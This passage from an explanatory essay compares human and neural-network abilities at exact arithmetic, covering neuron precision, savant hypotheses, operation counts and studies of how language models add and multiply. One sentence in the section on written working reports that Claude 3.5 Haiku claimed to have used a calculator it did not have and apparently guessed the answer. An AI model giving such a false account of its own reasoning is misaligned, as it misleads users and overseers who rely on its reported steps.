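These cells represent quantities in analogue form, as a continuous voltage or firing rate, so any small disturbance changes the value. A slide rule has the same weakness. To multiply 47 by 86, it adds the base-ten logarithms 1.6721 and 1.9345 to get 3.6066, which is the logarithm of 4,042. If the sum is too large by 0.01, the answer is 4,136. An error of 2 per cent hardly matters to a locust that only has to jump in time, but exact multiplication requires every digit to be right.

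Carlsmith collected several estimates of how precise neurons are. One is that a neuron's voltage carries between six and seven bits, because noise blurs any difference smaller than about one part in a hundred. Another is that the strength of a synapse carries at least 4.7 bits, or about 26 distinguishable levels, though some research suggests that synapses can have as few as two levels. Getting exactly 4,042 takes 13 bits, because the error has to be less than half a unit, or about one part in 8,000.

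A brain could reduce the error by averaging many cells, but the number of cells needed grows with the square of the improvement. At seven bits, a typical error in 47 × 86 would be about 32. Reducing that to half a unit would take about 4,000 independent copies of the calculation, and the rounded answer would still be wrong about a third of the time. For Sanz's sixteen-digit product, the same approach would take about 5 × 10^27 copies. A brain has fewer than 10^11 neurons, so averaging enough copies could make a small product exact, but not a long one.

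Engineers face the same choice when they design circuits. According to figures that Carlsmith cites, multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes four to eight transistors in analogue form and about 3,000 in digital form. But the analogue circuit is accurate to only about one part in 256, so its answer to 47 × 86 could easily be off by 16. Reducing that error to half a unit by averaging would take about 1,000 copies of the circuit, or 4,000 to 8,000 transistors. The digital circuit gives the exact answer, 4,042, with about 3,000. The analogue design therefore needs fewer transistors when a rough answer is enough, but the digital one soon needs fewer when the answer has to be exact.

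Sarpeshkar argues in *Analog Versus Digital* that the most efficient computers would mix analogue and digital methods and spread the work over many wires, and that the brain probably does this. Long multiplication could work the same way if an analogue circuit estimated each single-digit product and something then rounded the estimate to the nearest entry in the times table. The nearest entry to 56 is 54, so 7 × 8 would round correctly if the error were less than 1.8 per cent. A seven-bit signal could be that precise, though 63 and 64 would be harder to tell apart, so imprecision alone doesn't explain why people can't multiply digits this way.

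The wiring of these cells is a bigger obstacle. In the locust, one input is the speed of an edge, the other is the size of an object, and the output goes to the neurons that control jumping and flight. Nobody has found a way for a person to feed the digits 7 and 8 into a similar cell and read off the result. Logarithmic coding also restricts what a circuit can do. *Scaling Our World View* points out that a network using it can multiply easily but must convert its signals back before it can add the original quantities. Long multiplication requires alternating between the two operations.

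Exact arithmetic needs more than people's approximate sense of number, though that sense might seem a more suitable starting point than vision. Gallistel and colleagues (2005) argue that the brain represents both continuous quantities and numbers of objects as magnitudes, which behave like the real numbers. Carrying a 1 depends on each whole number having a next one, but a magnitude has no next magnitude, just as there is no next longest line after a given one. To do exact arithmetic, a brain needs some way to treat 4,042 and 4,043 as different numbers, however close the two magnitudes are.

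### The hidden-arithmetic hypothesis

In 1999 Allan Snyder and John Mitchell made the bolder suggestion that every human brain can do very fast arithmetic with whole numbers, but that only savants can access this ability. A savant is someone, often autistic, who has an exceptional skill, such as naming the weekday for any date, that stands out from their other abilities. The proposal would explain how some people who struggle with everyday tasks can calculate faster than most educated adults. It would also mean that ordinary people's slow mental arithmetic is a poor measure of what their brains can compute.

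*Explaining and inducing savant skills* (Snyder, 2009) extends the idea to savant skills in general. On this account, the brain usually packages information into concepts and labels before a person becomes aware of it, and inhibits access to the earlier stages. In savants this inhibition fails, so they can use information that others never notice. The reasoning, according to an article in Discover magazine, is that the brain judges an object's distance from small differences between the images in the two eyes and recognises faces by analysing countless details, and most people are aware of neither calculation. Snyder believes that technology might one day give non-autistic people the same access.

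The examples from vision show that the brain computes a great deal outside awareness, but not that any of this computation is exact arithmetic with whole numbers. Judging distance from two images means comparing analogue signals, and an error of a few per cent does little harm. Someone who gained access to those signals might become better at judging distances, but would have no obvious way to use them to find 47 × 86. To support the claim about arithmetic, an experiment that brought out savant skills in ordinary people would have to make them faster at exact arithmetic, not just more observant.

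Savants' skills may also come from unusual learning. Pring and Hermelin gave unfamiliar problems to a savant who could calculate calendar dates and to a mathematician. At the start, the savant made no errors, while the mathematician made some. Pring and Hermelin concluded that the savant quickly recognised new rules and relationships and could adapt what he knew to tasks he had never practised. They linked this to a style of thinking, common among autistic savants, that keeps details separate instead of fusing them into a whole. A ready-made calendar calculator in the brain would not explain success on new tasks. Snyder could reply that spotting rules so quickly is a sign of access to less-processed information. Results from one savant can't show which explanation is right.

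A speed test would be more decisive. If even a millionth of the brain's 10^15 operations per second were exact digit steps, the brain would do a billion of them every second. A savant with access to the results would need only enough time to read the problem and enter the answer. At a fast typist's ten characters per second, a sixteen-digit answer takes 1.6 seconds to type. Sanz took ten times as long, and he and other trained calculators use methods that anyone can learn. A savant who reliably multiplied two eight-digit numbers within three or four seconds would be strong evidence for arithmetic outside awareness.

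The Autism Research Centre's *The Exceptional Calculation Project* may provide better data. It is comparing mental calculation in autistic and non-autistic adults and looking for features of brain structure and function associated with exceptional skill. The Centre says the link between autism and such abilities remains poorly understood. For now, the hidden-arithmetic hypothesis may explain the abilities of a few remarkable people, but there is little evidence that it applies to everyone else.

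### What a fair test would measure

How good people seem at mathematics depends heavily on how accurate their answers have to be. Gilmore, McCarthy and Spelke (2007) note in *Symbolic arithmetic knowledge without instruction* that adults, children and even infants can add two groups of dots and compare the total with a third group, as long as a rough answer is enough. Exact arithmetic with written numbers usually takes children years of instruction and drill.

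People would perform best on a test with dots, but it would mainly test vision. A computer running a network like EfficientNet-B2 would need about a billion operations to process the picture and one to add the two totals. Good results would therefore add little to Moravec's estimate from vision. A test with exact symbols leaves out most of that visual work and measures how quickly a person can carry out a chain of reliable steps.

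The most useful test would vary the accuracy required. Researchers could time people as they work out the same products to within 20 per cent, 5 per cent, 1 per cent and exactly. If the brain has fast whole-number arithmetic that people can partly access, exact answers should take hardly any longer than rough ones. If it has only analogue quantities and learned digits, the times should rise sharply when a rough sense of size is no longer accurate enough and people have to calculate.

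## What artificial neural networks show

According to an argument older than today's language models, a digital mind that learned everything from examples might calculate as clumsily as people do, even on chips that multiply perfectly. Fiction and forecasts about AI often assume instead that a thinking machine would have every skill of an ordinary computer, including instant multiplication. An amateur can build a basic adding circuit in a weekend, yet people spend years learning to add and multiply and remain slow and error-prone. In this argument, the cause is the way people learn rather than the neurons they learn with. A general learning system, already organised around sight and speech, picks up arithmetic late and stores much of it as remembered phrases.

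Critics replied that such a machine could use a calculator program, or that someone would soon build a version without the flaw. Others suspected that all neural networks are poor at exact arithmetic, since the artificial networks of the time were hard to train even to add. Engineers can now test this with language models, whose operations they can count instead of estimating them from cells and synapses.

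### Counting a model's operations

A language model writes text in tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. The model consists mainly of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. Many large models use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for any one token. To produce a token, the computer multiplies each active parameter by an incoming signal and adds the result to a running sum, which takes about two floating-point operations per parameter. This count leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which adds fairly little in short texts. Many estimates of the brain's computing power assign the same two operations to a synaptic event.

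Suppose a model with 10^11 active parameters writes 200 tokens of working to multiply two numbers. The cost is

2 × 10^11 × 200 = 4 × 10^13 operations,

for a product that a processor computes in one instruction. About half of these operations are themselves multiplications. The chip therefore does 20 trillion multiplications reliably in order to produce one that may be wrong. The model can't feed 47 and 86 into one of them, any more than a person can into a synapse.

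At the working value of 10^15 operations per second, Sanz's brain performs about three times as many operations during a single digit step as this model does for the whole product. But the model actually performs its operations, and all of them go into producing the next token. The brain's figure is an estimate of the operations needed to model its neurons, and it includes whatever else Sanz's brain was doing at the time.

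### Adding on a dial

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three language models with six to eight billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0 per cent right, GPT-J 80.5 per cent and Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent.

A model represents each number as a long list of values. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these lists trace out a kind of helix. One component grows steadily with the number, and others move in circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100. To add two numbers, the model in effect adds their angles on each circle. Take 47 + 86. On the circle that repeats every 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 47 is at 252 degrees (the position of 7) and 86 is at 216 (the position of 6). The sum is 468 degrees, or one full turn plus 108 degrees, which is the position of 3. On the circle that repeats every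 100, the angles are 169.2 and 309.6 degrees, and their sum is at the position of 33. The steady component shows that the total is somewhat over 100, so the answer is 133.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with one number changed, then replaced its internal values for that number with values calculated from the helix for the original number. This shifted the model's output back towards the original answer by 7.21 units on their scale, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's actual internal values for the original number. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses for addition. It explains less for multiplying by 1.5, where the figures were 5.16 and 7.86.

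GPT-J, a language model with about six billion parameters, answers a two-digit addition problem with a single token, which takes about 12 billion operations to produce. Worked digit by digit, the same problem takes two single-digit additions and perhaps a carry. The model gets about one in five of these problems wrong.

Other models seem to have something more like a memorised table. Anthropic's study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examines the inner workings of one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to a review of the study, one part of the model responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and makes an answer ending in 5 more likely. Both methods arose from training on text, without anyone designing them, and neither resembles the adding circuits of the chips the models run on.

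### Why long multiplication is hard to learn

Multiplication is much harder for models. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. It had two layers, each with four attention heads, which fetch information from earlier tokens. It got about 81 per cent of the individual digits right but fewer than 1 per cent of the complete answers. Neither longer training nor using twelve layers helped.

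The network produced the digits of its answers in order, starting with the units. It soon learned the first two digits and the last one, and later the third, but never the four in between. Each of those four depends on many pairs of digits and on the carries from all earlier columns. The researchers found that the network had settled into a state that left out many of these dependencies. It stayed there because training works through small adjustments that each reduce the network's errors, and no small adjustment led out of that state.

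The same network learned the task when the researchers changed its training. At first the examples included written working, such as 48 + 360 between 12 × 34 and its answer. The researchers then removed eight tokens of this working at each pass through the data, until only the question and answer remained. The trained network wrote its answers directly and got every test product right. It had developed a sort of memory for partial products. Heads in the first layer each combined a pair of digits and stored the result at an earlier position in the text, and heads in the second layer collected the results needed for each column.

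A second fix used no written working. The researchers trained the network to predict each column's running total while it learned to write the digits. In 47 × 86, the totals are 42, 84 and 40. Sanz has to keep these same totals in mind during cross-multiplication. With this extra training, the two-layer network reached 99 per cent.

In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) had five small, ordinary language models with public parameters answer 16,991 multiplication problems directly. The problems ranged from single-digit pairs to three-digit by four-digit numbers. Accuracy ranged from 25.0 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B to 60.8 per cent for Qwen3.5-0.8B, which did better than a model from the same family with more than twice as many parameters.

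When the larger sister model, Qwen3.5-2B, was wrong, its answer was off by only 1.1 per cent on average. In the tens column, 92.7 per cent of its wrong digits had the correct parity (odd or even), compared with about 44 per cent by chance. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model represents a digit's parity more reliably than its exact value. The network that Bai and colleagues successfully trained had a structure that would allow this, with the even digits arranged in one pentagon and the odd digits in another. But the Llama and Gemma models showed no such pattern, so it isn't a general rule.

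People's mistakes also follow a pattern, since many of their wrong products are correct for a neighbouring problem in the times table. In both cases, the errors suggest a learned skill that produces roughly the right answer but is unreliable on the exact digits.

### What written working costs

Most people need paper to multiply long numbers, and models also do much better when they can write out their steps. Balter and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, found that the model they tested favoured splitting a product into parts over multiplying in columns, much as an adult splits 47 × 86 into tens and units. Its accuracy fell when they trained it towards one particular method.

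Writing out the steps of a calculation only helps if each step is small enough. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a model with 10.6 million parameters that splits 983 × 43 into six products, starting with 900 × 40 = 36,000. It gets the digit products and the zeros right, and it almost always adds two numbers correctly. But the format requires it to add all the products in one step, up to nine in some problems, and it gets none of its long multiplications right. A person adding six numbers without keeping a running total would probably fail at the same point.

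The best measurements of how many tokens language models use to work through arithmetic come from Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*. They tested eight leading models of the time on problems with numbers of up to 15 significant digits and told them not to use a calculator or write code. GPT-5 got 97.8 per cent of the multiplications right when it could reason at length, writing an average of 8,749 tokens for each. With minimal reasoning, it wrote an average of 21 tokens and got 14.2 per cent right. The researchers could not verify that the commercial models followed the instruction, so they treat those models' scores as upper limits.

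OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size, but the developers of several other models have disclosed how many parameters are active for each token: 5.1 billion for GPT OSS 120B, 22 billion for Qwen3 235B and 37 billion for DeepSeek v3.1. These figures, with the rule of two operations per parameter, give the number of operations a model uses to multiply two numbers.

| Model | Tokens per product | Exactly right | Operations per product |
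|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B, long working | 1,820 | 87.2% | 1.9 × 10^13 |
| Qwen3 235B, long working | 5,789 | 64.2% | 2.5 × 10^14 |
| Qwen3 235B, direct answer | 22 | 18.2% | 1.0 × 10^12 |
| DeepSeek v3.1, long working | 6,921 | 63.6% | 5.1 × 10^14 |
| DeepSeek v3.1, direct answer | 12 | 20.2% | 8.9 × 10^11 |

The operation counts leave out reading the question and the instructions. Reading them adds little to the total when the model writes out long working, but it may take several times as many operations as writing a direct answer.

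The steps a model writes out don't always show how it found its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku did get the square root of 0.64 from the square root of 64, as it wrote. But when it had to find the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and it seems to have guessed.

Newer models are more accurate. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, failed at products of four-digit numbers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that leading models stayed above 50 per cent for numbers of up to eight digits, while the accuracy of smaller models fell sharply at four digits and every model failed at 15. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each scored 35 out of 35 on products of up to nine digits in an informal check, *LLM Mental Math*. No model had solved the nine-digit problem in May 2025. The failures at 15 digits are hard to reconcile with GPT-5's 97.8 per cent,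 but the tests probably differed in how much working they allowed. These scores don't measure how many operations each answer took.

A model with a calculator or a programming tool can do arithmetic accurately as long as it enters the right calculation. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models often use such tools for large calculations. But a model with 10^11 active parameters that writes 50 tokens to call a calculator uses 10^13 operations to request a single instruction. Kreitner and colleagues object that a model that sends every sum to an outside program has to wait for the result and can't use the numbers in its internal calculations along the way.

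### Networks that multiply cheaply

Some networks multiply with far less computing. Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty of multiplication to long-range dependency, where a digit of the answer depends on digits far away in the text. Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that the difficulty comes from writing the numbers in a line. In school multiplication, each step involves only neighbouring digits and a carry.

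Wei lays out two binary numbers along the sides of a grid. Each cell holds the product of one digit from each number. The values then slide diagonally towards one edge, where they add up and pass on their carries. Each step in a cell depends only on the cells next to it. A network with 321 parameters learned this rule in 15 seconds from numbers of two to six binary digits. It then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits and made no errors in the tests.

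An eight-digit decimal number fits into 27 binary digits, so one of Sanz's products would need a grid of 54 by 27 cells and about 29 rounds. The network spends roughly 600 operations on each cell in each round:

54 × 27 × 29 × 600 ≈ 2.5 × 10^7 operations.

That is still 25 million times what a processor needs, but only about a millionth of what GPT OSS 120B used for an average product.

The grid already contains all the products of single binary digits, lined up for addition, so part of the multiplication is done before the network starts. But Wei gave the same grid to five other networks, including a transformer with 6,625 parameters, and all of them failed on longer numbers. They had learned each step perfectly but made errors when they repeated it many times. The successful network rounds every cell to a whole number after each step, which removes small errors before they can grow. Zylberberg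 and colleagues proposed that the brain does something similar, settling on one definite result before it starts the next step.

Kreitner and colleagues kept the transformer but changed how it receives numbers. Ordinary models split a long number into several tokens. In their scheme, BitTokens, each number is one token made from the 64 binary digits that store it on a computer in floating-point format. A model with 117 million parameters, trained on 30 million examples of each type of problem, got 97.8 per cent of products exactly right, the same score GPT-5 got with long working. It got 78.4 per cent when each digit was a separate token, and 29.0 per cent when tokens contained several digits.

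This model used about eight tokens, or 1.8 billion operations, to read the problem and write the answer. GPT OSS 120B used ten thousand times as many operations. But the advantage did not extend to problems that need several arithmetic operations in a row. When the researchers trained models only to find the mean of a short list, the versions that wrote their answers over several tokens did much better than the one that had to produce the whole number at once. Even with a well-chosen format, a network can do only a limited amount of computation in a single step.

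### How far the comparison with brains goes

The models that Kreitner and colleagues tested also used far more operations than the multiplication required. The factors in their problems averaged roughly eight or nine digits, so a product took about as many digit steps as one of Sanz's. At 127 steps per product, GPT OSS 120B used 1.5 × 10^11 operations per digit step, Qwen3 235B used 2 × 10^12, and DeepSeek v3.1 used 4 × 10^12. If GPT-5 has 10^11 active parameters, which is only a guess, it used 1.4 × 10^13 operations per digit step, about a tenth of the figure for Sanz.

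At 100 tokens per second, GPT-5 would take 87 seconds to generate 8,749 tokens, compared with Sanz's 16 seconds. Estimating its computing power from its speed at arithmetic would give one or two operations per second, which is too low by a factor of about 10^13. Its other operations are useful, since models of this kind write programs, translate and answer questions in most fields. Bolton and colleagues, who report that small language models multiply badly, also mention that language models have helped to prove a result about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

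So a system can have a lot of useful computing power and still be slow and wasteful at exact arithmetic. This is the strongest reply to the argument that slow mental arithmetic proves the brain can't do 10^15 useful operations per second, but it isn't evidence that the brain does. A sceptic can point out that models probably waste operations on other tasks too. GPT OSS 120B multiplied more accurately than DeepSeek v3.1 with less than a twentieth of the operations, so the operation counts reflect how engineers built and trained each model rather than the minimum the task requires.

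Models also resemble people in how they use their operations. A model works in serial steps, one token at a time, and each step uses an enormous amount of parallel computation that the model can't divide among separate sums. Psychologists describe deliberate thought in much the same way. Unlike a person, though, a model doesn't lose partial results, because its earlier tokens stay available exactly as it wrote them. Models work serially because engineers designed them to write one token after another, but nobody knows why human thought has this limit.

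Models may split products as people do partly because they learn from text that people wrote, including worked sums that follow human methods. They are therefore not an independent example of how a learned mind would do arithmetic. Wei's network and BitTokens show that a network can learn to multiply with little computation if the numbers are given in a suitable form. The old argument that a digital mind might be bad at sums was right about models trained on ordinary text, but the weakness isn't inherent in learning.

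Retraining can improve a network's arithmetic more than practice improves a person's. Years of abacus practice make a person perhaps a hundred times faster. Bai and colleagues raised a network's accuracy from under 1 per cent to 100 per cent by training its connections differently, without changing its wiring. This is like adjusting every synapse in a brain without rewiring it, which Carlsmith's definition of capacity seems to allow. The result suggests that a brain's wiring might also allow much better arithmetic than practice ever produces. This is only a hint, because the network became more accurate rather than faster and had nothing else to learn. Engineers could also measure its errors on every digit and correct all its connections at once, which no teacher can do with a pupil.
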